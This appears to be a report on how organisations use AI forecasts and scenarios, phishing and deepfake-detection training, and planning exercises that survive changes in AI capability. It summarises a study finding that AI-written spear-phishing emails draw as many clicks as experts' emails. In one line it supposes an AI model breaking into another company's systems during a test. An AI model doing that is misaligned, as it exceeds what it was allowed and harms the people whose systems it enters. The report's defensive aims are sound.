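The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. The scenario team was also partly responsible for the confusion. It acknowledged that it had not reported its old medians prominently, and its forecasting website showed Lifland's figures by default, which the team has since changed. The scenario also describes the speed of progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess", so a reader could easily have taken the year for a median as well. The table also shows that two team members' forecasts were 11 years apart when they started writing, a disagreement that could not appear in the story.

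The newspapers' version is now out of date too. The forecasters' latest median dates for a superhuman AI researcher fall in 2027, the year OpenBrain builds one in the scenario. By the time of those forecasts, a reader who had learned in January that the danger was "pushed back to 2030" was probably further from the forecasters' view than one who remembered only the scenario's title.

Not every reader cared about the date. A writer for the New England Skeptical Society (2026) described the timeline as a small point of criticism and asked whether adding 20 years would make anyone feel much better. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, described the scenario as "so far remarkably accurate". The date would matter a great deal to an emergency planner, because a ministry with 20 years can train new staff and replace its computer systems, while one with two years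 has to rely on its existing staff and systems. Press coverage and blogs are only indirect evidence of what officials believe. A survey of officials who read *AI 2027* in 2025 would be more informative, particularly if it asked when they expect a superhuman coder and where they got that date.

### Five futures instead of one

One way to avoid a misleading date is to publish several scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, ranging from a plateau to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one developer leads or many do. Each scenario has two endings.

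The Centre for Future Generations also published its method. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a binding international safety agreement exists, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the scenarios over several rounds of expert comments. They set April 2025 as the cutoff for content.

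Each scenario also lists its assumptions, so readers can check them one by one. The Plateau scenario has four, and some have held up better than others. One is that capabilities hit a ceiling, with progress levelling off by late 2026, but the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled between July and November that year. Another is that agents struggle with complex tasks of many steps, which is hard to reconcile with Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours. A third is that funding dries up, but the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) says that external funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% in 2025.

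The remaining assumption, that organisations adopt AI gradually, has held up better. According to the same report, only around one in four firms use AI. A planner who dropped the whole Plateau scenario because its AI is too weak would also lose the assumption of slow adoption, which could well hold even with much stronger AI.

One of the Centre's yes-or-no questions is whether AI research is automated, and the answer is "yes" only if AI makes the whole process at least three times faster. The 1.7-fold speed-up that the AI Futures Project estimated for Anthropic would count as "no". The Centre also discarded every combination in which the US and China are in an AI arms race without automated research, because it thought them unrealistic. It therefore has no scenario for a race that starts while AI's contribution is large but below the threshold.

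The set also has no scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. The researchers left this out because they considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, although they did not think it unlikely. Someone who reads all five scenarios and sees misuse wherever such models are public could easily conclude that it is nearly certain.

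### The UK government's scenarios

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, so readers can see how an official set aged. It developed the original in 2023, in time for the AI Safety Summit that November. Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but was not published until April 2025, about 17 months after the summit. The report includes a warning that parts of it might soon be out of date.

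They used a method similar to the Centre's. Five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, gave 32 combinations. Testing the outcomes against one another left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the final five. The June 2026 edition says that departments across government used the old one to test their policies and that it was in regular demand. So officials were still relying on a 2023 view of AI at a time when the best models could do many hours of programming on their own. This is the clearest sign that officials, as well as journalists, keep using old scenarios.

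The most cautious of the 2023 scenarios, "AI Disappoints", is now the most visibly outdated. In it, AI improves only somewhat after the early 2020s, and investors look for the next big thing. Progress also slows in its replacement, "Slow Burn", but AI there writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Both scenarios score 1 out of 5 for capability, so an official who compared only the scores would see no change between the two editions, although the lowest plausible level of AI in 2030 is now much higher.

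The new edition adds a scenario in which AI mostly helps workers, to give a more balanced picture. It also separates how widely people use AI from how many jobs it displaces, which the old set had combined. It describes outcomes in 2030 rather than tracking individual models, because details about models could soon be outdated.

This protects the scenarios better than the evidence behind them. The introduction says that the length of software tasks AI can complete rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is one doubling about every three months. An annex to the same report gives a doubling time of about seven months. A department that took its growth rate from the annex would start with an outdated figure, even though the report was new.

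The government's fastest scenario, "Take-Off", has AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. That would be slower than the AI Futures Project's middle scenario if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 and later advances followed as quickly as the project's forecasters expect. The forecasters may well be wrong, but a department that wants to test its plans against very fast progress should not assume that "Take-Off" is the upper limit.

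### From a forecast to a plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, according to the project, it would have arrived in 2030.

The form of the scenarios has changed along with their purpose. In *AI 2027*, everyone does what the authors expect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the new story America makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably and try to thwart it when that serves their interests. The story runs year by year to 2040, and more than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as how each country would check the other's data centres. Alexander says that anyone with another proposal should have to show that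 it would lead to an outcome at least as good as the plan's.

The year in the title is now the result of a policy, so newspapers cannot easily report that the authors have postponed it. But there may still be too little time to carry out the plan. While drafting it, the authors wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. According to Alexander, the technology to verify such an agreement would take one or two years to prepare. If work began in the month the plan came out, the technology would be ready between July 2027 and July 2028. The forecasters' medians for a later milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, are now in 2027, so the technology might come too late.

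Readers have questioned the politics more than the technology. One commenter on the launch post pointed out that the scenario covers many possibilities but not a US government takeover of the AI companies. In the *AI 2040 Plan A* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader struggled to see who such documents are for and thought much of the plan was too strange to persuade policymakers.

### Fiction for planners

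P. W. Singer, a political scientist, and August Cole, a writer and former journalist, use novels and short stories to reach the same audience. They call the genre "useful fiction", meaning invented stories about real technology and research. Their novel *Ghost Fleet* (2015) describes a war between the United States and China, and *Burn-In* (2020) follows an FBI agent with a robot partner in a Washington transformed by automation. Both have extensive endnotes citing sources for the technology.

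Cole and Singer claim that people who would never finish a report will read a story, remember it and pass it on. Armed forces have commissioned such stories, but that does not show that readers make better decisions afterwards. Studies of stories in general have found a modest average effect on beliefs. Cole and Singer's endnotes are worth copying because they let a reader check how old each assumption is. However, someone who remembers the story's robot partner five years later is unlikely to remember the note.

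### Concrete and broad scenarios

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, October 2025), Turner and Kokotajlo argue that anyone proposing an AI policy should write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better. Someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI might find that they cannot say what would happen next. When Turner and Kokotajlo wrote out the pause between the US and China in their own plan, they realised that much of the technology for verifying it did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

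Turner and Kokotajlo acknowledge that writing scenarios has drawbacks. A story cannot show which parts its writer is sure of, because it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Debates can get stuck on unimportant details, and writers may become more confident without having resolved what confused them. Turner and Kokotajlo think the biggest risk is anchoring too much on one scenario, and the laboratory experiments on imagined events also give reason to worry about this. The two try to reduce the risk by writing many scenarios with different starting conditions. That broadens the range of events readers consider, but Phadnis and colleagues' experiment with experts suggests that it may not make readers less confident.

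The Government Office for Science has good reasons to be less specific. It writes for every department and asks each to work out what a scenario would mean in its own area. Health and transport officials can both use the statement that AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but a story about OpenBrain would help neither much. Readers are also less likely to mistake a broad statement for a prediction about a particular month.

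But broad scenarios are hard to grade. The Office does not estimate how likely each one is, and it expects the real future to combine elements of all five, so almost no outcome could show the set to be wrong. Broad scenarios also go out of date, as "AI Disappoints" did, and their breadth makes this harder to notice. When Kokotajlo changed his forecast, newspapers in two countries reported it, but there was no such public signal that the British scenarios needed replacing, and officials went on using them.

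### Keeping readers up to date

Version numbers and tables of changes make it easier for readers to notice that a scenario has aged, but neither is fully reliable. A version number is the simplest method, but readers can still confuse editions with similar titles. The two British sets are called *AI 2030 Scenarios* and *AI Scenarios 2030*, so an official who searches for one could easily open the other. The new edition has a table that explains how each scenario changed, which is more useful than a number alone, but readers still need to check it against the scenarios. The table lists the access score for "Slow Burn" as rising from 1 to 2, while the score in the scenario itself is 3.

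Stating the date of a scenario's assumptions helps only if readers see it. The older British report shows "Updated 28 April 2025" above the title, although the text describes the world of late 2023. The Centre for Future Generations gives its cutoff date in the section on method, but it also distributes its narratives as a separate document, and people who receive only the narratives may never learn the date. Printing the date at the start of each scenario would be safer.

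Readers can learn from public grading which parts of a scenario still hold, if its predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong. The AI Futures Project published its grades in February 2026, ten months after its scenario, so anyone who used the scenario in an exercise during 2025 had to judge its accuracy themselves. Authors who grade their own predictions also have an interest in the result. The project partly offsets this by paying outsiders $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

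Corrections work best when they appear where people will find the original claim. The note on the *AI 2027* site does this and links to the authors' latest forecasts. The January post about the newspapers' errors has a note at the top that directs readers to the April 2026 forecasts. But the authors have published two updates since then, and the November update reverses much of the delay that the post describes.

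## Field trials of training materials

Many courses on AI threats teach people to spot fakes by cues, which are flaws such as clumsy grammar in a phishing email or the wrong number of teeth in a generated face. These cues come from the generators that existed when the course was written. Looking for them becomes a habit, which is harder to replace than an old forecast that people can update by looking up the new one.

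### How a cue expires

A cue helps people spot fakes only while it is more common in fakes than in genuine material. Suppose a course designer compares 100 generated faces with 100 photographs and finds odd teeth in 30 of the fakes and two of the photographs. If trainees reject every face with odd teeth, 30 of the 32 faces they reject will be fake. If a new generator then produces normal teeth every time, the same rule will reject two photographs and none of the 100 fakes. An untrained person has no such rule to misapply, and is less likely to trust a face because its teeth look normal.

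The flaws in AI-generated faces have changed as generators have improved. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, inspected 100 faces from each of five generators. Between 20% and 50% of the faces from StyleGAN3 (2021) had malformed teeth, but none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) or GPT-5 (2025) did. Among faces with glasses, more than half from each of the three older models had glasses with mismatched sides, but none from the two newer models did. Most of the newer models' faces looked too perfect, but that cue may not last either, since users can ask for a plainer picture.

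Spelling mistakes are also becoming a less reliable sign of fraud. In December 2024, the FBI warned in *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* that foreign criminals were using AI translation to limit their errors. Colleagues still make typing mistakes, so employees who rely on spelling will increasingly trust fraudulent messages and suspect real ones.

### Phishing training at work

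The strongest evidence on phishing training comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large US healthcare organisation. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the trial, which included 19,789 employees. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different messages. Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw an error page, while the others who clicked saw one of four training pages. Two of these pages gave general advice, and two pointed out the warning signs in the email the employee had just clicked on. One page of each kind was interactive.

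Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of message mattered far more. The least successful message, about an Outlook password, drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about holiday policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Employees who had recently finished the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it many months earlier.

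The trial is weak evidence about outdated cues, because most employees barely looked at the cues. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Each additional non-interactive session completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing. Selection probably explains part of this increase, since only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, but the interactive sessions showed no such pattern.

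An earlier and more discouraging trial, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. It found that training people after they clicked did not make them more resilient and could make them more susceptible. A later study, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), suggested that the training may cause misunderstanding and overconfidence. According to Ho and colleagues, it also found that trained employees did no better than those who received only emails warning of consequences if they failed again. The benefit may therefore come mostly from being reminded that phishing exists, and that reminder does not go out of date.

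Unlike these trials, the experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared AI's emails with people's. Emails that AI produced without human help drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same share as emails by human experts. Emails that AI produced with a person's help drew clicks from 56%, and control emails from 12%. About 40% of recipients in the two AI groups mentioned personalisation as a reason for trusting the message, compared with about 20% in the human expert group. It is expensive for experts to write personal emails to thousands of people, so a generic greeting used to be a reasonable sign of mass fraud. AI makes that cue less reliable, along with poor spelling. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are almost certainly no worse at this.

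### Training people to spot generated faces

Guo and colleagues used their list of flaws to train 524 people online. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five generators and to one of two courses. The general course covered the flaws of all five generators, and the specific course covered only those of the assigned generator. Before and after the course, participants tried to tell faces from their generator apart from real photographs. The table shows how often they were right when they saw one face at a time.

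| Generator | General course, before → after | Specific course, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

The newest generators' images were not the hardest to detect, presumably because untrained people already noticed their polished look. But the general course hardly helped with GPT-5, and it lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 by 6.8 points, mainly because participants began to mistake real photographs for generated ones. The course covered Stable Diffusion 3.5's flaws, so the drop probably came from also teaching flaws the model does not have. Of the trials described here, this one comes closest to showing that teaching cues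 from the wrong generator lowers accuracy.

Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test, and their accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons. The follow-up used the same generators as the original test, so it doesn't show whether the training would still help once generators lose the flaws people learned to spot. If people remember cues after the cues stop being valid, a memorable course could do more lasting harm than a forgettable one. The trial also had no untrained group, so some of the original gain may have come from practice.

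Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute course in spotting faces generated by StyleGAN3. The course showed people examples of flaws, such as a "middle tooth" or hair that met the face oddly, then let them practise with feedback. Ordinary participants without training recognised 31% of the fakes and performed worse than chance overall. A separate group of ordinary participants who took the course recognised 51%, which was no better than chance. Super-recognisers, who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces, recognised 41% without training and 64% with it.

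The two trials had different results for StyleGAN3, with Guo and colleagues' untrained participants right about 65% of the time. One likely reason is that Gray and colleagues left out faces with glasses or hats, where this kind of generator often makes mistakes. Criminals can also discard flawed images, so Gray and colleagues' harder test is probably more realistic.

Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as generators improve. They cite two earlier studies of passport photos that blend two people's faces. Training worked when the blends still had blurred hair and jawlines, but had no effect when researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler ones.

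Training people to spot fakes can also make them distrust real images. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), Rehman, Meier and colleagues gave some of their 184 participants a course and the others a coffee break, then tested both groups on real faces and on fakes from StyleGAN2 and a diffusion model (the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion). The trained group caught more fakes but also rejected more real faces.

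*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 30-minute session raised 32 US intelligence analysts' accuracy in telling real photographs from AI-generated pictures by 9 percentage points, from a baseline of 72%. The AI pictures in the test came from diffusion models such as Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Most of the gain was on real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. The 4-point gain on AI pictures could be due to chance. The session included seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw alone does not prove a picture is fake. That lesson should stay useful as generators change, but the researchers did not retest the analysts later.

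None of the four trials tested people on a generator newer than those the course covered, so they cannot show whether the gains carry over to newer ones. They did not cover cloned voices either. The polished look of GPT-5's images may also not help people detect impersonation, where the victim usually knows the face. The study *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reached the conclusion in its title using celebrity pictures from ChatGPT.

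### Procedures that work against any fake

Procedure-based training teaches people what to do when a certain kind of request arrives, however genuine it looks. An employee who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details can hang up and call the supplier on a number already on file. An organisation can also require a second person to approve large payments after a separate check. The quality of the fake doesn't matter, because the check uses a channel the attacker doesn't control. If nine employees in ten make the call and reach the right person, at most one fraudulent request in ten gets through.

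Procedures can still fail. An employee who calls the number in a fraudulent message will reach the criminal, and a second approver who watches the same fake video adds very little protection. Searching the web is not a safe substitute. Kamali and colleagues cite a study in which searching online to check false news stories could make people more likely to believe them.

Procedures also take time. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection would have shown the bridge's true condition however realistic the picture was, but no organisation can check everything this way. Call-backs therefore suit a few risky actions, such as moving money, sharing a login code or releasing personal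 data, but not every link in every email.

Reporting suspicious emails takes less effort, and there is some field evidence that it works. In their 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports could quickly reveal new phishing campaigns without creating too much work, and that people kept reporting over long periods. A few employees who report a phishing email can protect thousands of others, so it matters less if most people don't recognize the email as fake.

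None of these trials compares cue-based with procedure-based training, and Ho and colleagues' review of earlier phishing research does not mention one that does. The case for procedures therefore relies mostly on reasoning, and its weak point is the assumption that people under pressure will call back. An employer the size of UC San Diego Health could test this by teaching one group warning signs, having a second practise calling back, and giving a third no training. Six months later, it would send everyone a fake request for a login code, made with an old generator for half of each group and a new one for the other half. By Ho and colleagues' calculation, detecting a five-point difference among three groups takes about 2,700 people per group, or roughly 8,000 in all. If the first group resisted only the old fakes and the second resisted both equally, employers would have good reason to switch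 to teaching procedures.

### Official advice

The FBI has revised its list of signs of AI-generated content but still uses it. On 3 December 2024, it told the public to look for distorted hands and "unrealistic teeth or eyes". It also suggested agreeing on a secret word with family members, and hanging up and calling an organisation directly. On 15 May 2025, it published a notice about criminals impersonating senior US officials, which put verification at the top of the list. The notice replaced "teeth or eyes" with "facial features" and added that AI content was "often difficult to identify". The FBI may have moved verification to the top partly because this was a different kind of fraud. On 19 December 2025, FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) repeated the warning that AI content is hard to identify and still listed distorted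 hands as a sign. Both 2025 notices also tell people to listen closely for cloned voices, but acknowledge that these can sound nearly identical to the real ones.

Advice in the UK is similarly mixed. *How to spot a phishing email*, from the government campaign Stop! Think Fraud, still lists spelling mistakes and emails that don't use the recipient's name as signs of phishing, although it adds that phishing emails are becoming more sophisticated. In *Tips to help you identify the most common phishing attacks*, Northern Ireland's Cyber Security Centre calls it unrealistic to expect staff to identify every phishing email, then gives poor spelling as a sign to look for. The police service Report Fraud instead tells people to verify the sender's identity, and its protective steps don't include checking the spelling. *Protect your business online*, a Northern Irish guide for companies, is more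 specific, telling staff never to use contact details from the email itself. The University of Surrey warns that AI makes the traditional signs "unreliable".

A short list of warning signs may be worth keeping, because crude frauds still circulate and a badly misspelt message supposedly from a bank deserves suspicion. But people may take a message without mistakes to be genuine. Agencies could prevent much of this by adding a sentence above the list saying that a message with none of these signs could also be fraudulent.

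### Drills with a perfect fake

Drills should have people practise how to verify requests rather than try to spot fakes. For example, a labour ministry that wants to protect its income-support payments could have the real deputy minister video-call a clerk during a normal working day and ask for an urgent payment to a new account. Because the caller is real, this part of the drill won't go out of date as AI-generated likenesses improve. The clerk passes by ending the call and ringing the deputy minister's office on the number in the staff directory before paying anything. The drill also gets senior staff used to being checked by junior staff, which matters because a clerk who expects an angry reaction is less likely to call.

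The ministry should drill everyone who can release money, not only those who have made a mistake. In the hospital trial, about 10% of employees fell for the email in a typical month, so the rest received no training that month. Hundreds of people who had avoided seven emails clicked on the eighth. Evaluators can record how many clerks made the call, which number they used and how long the payment took. They should also occasionally run the drill with the staff directory unavailable, because an attacker who has broken into the ministry's network could change the directory's phone numbers.

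## Designing an exercise that survives a change in AI capability

The call-back drill works however good AI fakes become, because planners don't have to assume anything about the fakes. Most exercises do require an assumption about AI capability. A water company rehearsing an attack on its pumps, for example, has to decide how fast the attack moves and how many sites it hits. Planners can set such levels in several ways, and can combine methods.

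### Ways to set the capability level

The simplest choice is to base the exercise on the best AI available today. Planners write the plot, roles and questions early, leave blanks for anything that depends on AI, and fill them in from dated sources a week or two before the session. Participants find this level of capability easy to believe because it isn't speculative. But the late update only keeps the exercise valid on the day, and the lessons have to last much longer. If a new procedure takes nine months to introduce, staff will first use it against AI that is nine months newer than the AI they practised on.

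Planners can close that gap by projecting a trend to the last day on which anyone will rely on the exercise. If an exercise takes six months to prepare and its lessons must serve for another 18, the lead time in the drift formula is 24 months. The UK AI Security Institute has published two estimates of how long AI's time horizon on cyber tasks takes to double, 4.7 months and eight months. Over 24 months, the time horizon would grow 34-fold at the faster rate and 8-fold at the slower one. With a range that wide, any single projected figure is hard to defend, and participants who find it far-fetched may stop taking the exercise seriously. The method also works only for abilities that someone has measured repeatedly.

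Designers can avoid choosing a single AI capability level by running the same crisis at two or three. The plot and questions stay the same, so any difference in players' decisions is probably due to the capability level. This helps show which decisions depend on AI capability. It takes time, since a two-hour session leaves at most 40 minutes for each of three levels. Players may also anchor on the first level they see, so it helps to start some tables at the highest level and others at the lowest.

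Planners can also leave the AI's capability level to chance. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise in which participants draw a random AI incident and then a series of random injects. A planner could add capability levels to the cards, or keep the level secret and let players work it out from what the attack does, as real responders will have to. Players are then less likely to conclude that the organisers forecast one particular level. However, each group sees only one draw, and a group with an easy one may leave reassured. The exercise also can't test a capability level higher than the strongest one the planners wrote. A secret level needs a facilitator who can answer unexpected questions consistently.

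Finally, planners can describe AI's effects on responders in terms of speed, scale and cost, without naming a model or a score. An engineer can plan around "attackers can use this flaw six hours after the announcement" without knowing anything about AI. Such a description also covers changes with other causes. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by the security firm Mandiant, reports that the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing it to a second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). An exercise in which a minor alert can wait until morning is therefore out of date, although Mandiant does not consider AI the direct cause of 2025's breaches.

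Descriptions based on speed, scale and cost can go out of date without anyone noticing. "Six hours" doesn't name an AI model, so someone who opens the file two years later can't tell how old the figure is. Planners should keep a separate evidence note that gives the source and date of each figure. Speed, scale and cost also describe a faster version of a known attack better than a new kind of event, such as a company's AI model breaking into another company's systems during a test.

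For most organisations, the best approach is probably to describe each level of AI capability by its effects, play the crisis at three levels, and check the lowest level against current evidence shortly before the session. The choice of levels should depend mainly on the plan the exercise tests, and planners can borrow methods for choosing them from the military and banking.

### Assumption-based planning

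RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan 25 to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, argue that planners can reasonably extend current trends in a stable period such as the Cold War, but not when no single future is very likely. They start instead from what an organisation can know, which is the assumptions its existing plans rest on. The method has five steps:

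1. List the assumptions in the plan, including those that nobody wrote down. A water company's plan for fixing software flaws might assume that attackers need weeks to exploit one.
2. Find the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would fail without it, and vulnerable if a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers.
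3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that show an assumption is weakening.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps using the example of a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car if it breaks down is a hedging action. A water company has little influence over how fast attackers work, so it will mostly need hedging actions.

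The hardest part is noticing assumptions that everyone shares. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them it contains every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of, which tempts people to add one. He reports that a typical application finds one or two assumptions that the planners did not realise they were making. In late 2000, for example, a manufacturer's plans turned out to rely on the economic boom continuing. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company finished doing so.

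To find out what might overturn the Army's assumptions, Dewar and colleagues asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. Their questions showed which changes they thought possible and important, without requiring them to predict anything. Water engineers could do the same exercise with a two-year sleep. If several ask "Can attackers hit every water company on the same night?", the planners have found an assumption to test.

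Step 2 depends on people's sense of what is plausible, which is weak for AI. Dewar and colleagues warn that technical experts and others often underestimate how quickly change can happen. They also advise against shortening the list too early. Before the Soviet collapse, planners might well have crossed out the possibility that the military threat in Europe could disappear.

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove the value of a planning method, and they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. But planners can find a method useful even when it misses the problem that matters, just as participants in pandemic exercises found those exercises useful.

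### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates how much money a bank would lose. A reverse stress test starts with the loss and works backward to what could cause it. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) describes how the European Central Bank had 110 banks do this for geopolitical risk in 2026. Each bank had to write a scenario in which its main capital ratio, a measure of its best-quality capital relative to the risks it has taken, fell by at least three percentage points. Each was to choose the scenario that mattered most for its own business, not necessarily the most likely one.

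The banks chose very different scenarios. About a quarter included a Middle East conflict, while others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine, a trade dispute between China and the United States, or tensions around Taiwan. Some needed much larger shocks than others to reach the loss. The ECB says that a bank that needs an implausibly large shock may be very safe, or may have a model that does not respond properly to the scenario. If a water company can imagine its plan failing only against an implausibly capable AI, it should ask which explanation applies.

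The ECB also noted that banks could not assume new government support. Similarly, a water company in an exercise should not count on help from a national cyber team that every other company will be calling. The ECB found that many banks planned similar emergency measures, which might work less well if they all took them at once. Water companies that rely on the same few contractors have the same problem.

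The main advantage of building an AI exercise around the point where a plan fails is that planners can start without a forecast. They first ask how fast, widespread or cheap an attack would have to be for the plan to fail. The answer depends on their own staff and equipment, which they can measure. They then estimate when AI might reach that level. A poor estimate changes the date of the next review but doesn't invalidate the scenario.

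### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A water company runs its pumps with controllers from one supplier. When the supplier announces a flaw and releases a patch (a software fix), the company needs 72 hours to install it at every site. Attackers who study the announcement currently need 480 hours, or 20 days, to turn the flaw into a working attack. AI is halving that time every five months.

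After *t* months, attackers need 480 × 2^(−*t*/5) hours. The plan fails when this equals 72, which happens at:

*t* = 5 × log₂(480/72) = 5 × 2.74 = 13.7 months

The halving time is the least certain of these figures, so the planners also calculate the result for halving times of four and eight months. They label the 480-hour figure with the date 1 January 2027.

| Halving time | Attackers need 72 hours after | Date | Attackers need 6 hours after |
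|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10.9 months | Late November 2027 | 25 months |
| 5 months | 13.7 months | Late February 2028 | 32 months |
| 8 months | 21.9 months | Late October 2028 | 51 months |

The review date has to leave time to change the plan. Suppose the company needs five months to buy new software and train a night crew. On the fastest trend the plan fails after 10.9 months, so the work must begin within 5.9 months, by late June 2027. The planners set the review for 1 June to leave a few weeks to complete it. If the true halving time is eight months, they will have spent a few days on a review about 11 months earlier than necessary. Setting the date by the eight-month trend could leave the company unprotected for most of a year.

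The same calculation gives a signpost for an early review. On the fastest trend, attackers who need 72 × 2^(5/4) = 171 hours, or about a week, will need only 72 hours five months later. If the measured time falls below a week at any point before June, the company should not wait for the review date.

The company can also use the formula to work out what it would gain by patching faster. Cutting the patching time from 72 to 36 hours delays the failure by one halving time, or five months in the central case. A further five months would require patching in 18 hours. At some point it will be cheaper to prepare for attacks that arrive before the patch does. The 72 hours is also an assumption. If a drill showed that patching takes 110 hours, the plan would fail after 10.6 months. Automox, a company that sells patching software, cites Verizon data for 2026 in which organisations took a median of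 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. A water company that took that long would already be too slow to stop the 480-hour attackers.

### What real figures do to the example

Real measurements of attackers' speed are harder to use than the example's invented figure. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven days in 2025. On average, attacks now begin before the patch is released. A halving formula can't produce a negative number, and a planner who put this average into the example would conclude that the plan had already failed.

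A company needs to plan both for flaws that attackers learn about from the announcement and for flaws that they find before the supplier does. The average includes both kinds, but the 72-hour plan is for the first. Fast patching does nothing against the first attacks on flaws that the supplier hasn't found yet. The six-hour version of the exercise provides some practice for these, because staff must protect the pumps without a patch.

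Other firms measure something different under nearly the same name. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports the security firm Rapid7's figures for the time between a flaw's publication and its listing in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are using. The median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days. If those figures are a year apart, the median is halving about every 16 months and the mean about every 11, both far more slowly than in the example. The interval may also include the time CISA takes to update its catalogue.

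Time to exploit in 2025 was minus 7, 5 or 28.5 days, depending on the measure. Dewar and colleagues require a signpost to be unambiguous, and "time to exploit" alone is not. The planners should write down one publisher, one definition and either the mean or the median, and keep to that choice. They should also have a second, independent signpost, since Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions to need several.

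### Playing the example at three speeds

The planners choose 480 hours because it is the current level, 72 because the plan fails at that level, and 6 because no plausible improvement in patching could keep up. Each session opens with the same message, in which the supplier announces on a Thursday afternoon that a flaw gives an intruder full control of the pumps. Players decide what to do that night, who has to approve it, and what to tell hospitals and other customers that depend on the water supply.

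If the attackers need 480 hours to get ready, the existing plan works. Engineers test the patch on a spare controller, wait for a night of low demand and finish with 17 days to spare. At 72 hours, they finish just as the attackers are ready, so any delay leaves sites open to attack. Players have to choose between skipping the test and patching the most exposed sites first. At six hours, the patch will arrive too late at most sites. Players then discuss cutting the controllers off from the network and running the pumps by hand, and how many nights the staff could keep that up.

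| Lesson | 480 hours | 72 hours | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an up-to-date list of sites that use the controllers | Holds | Holds | Holds |
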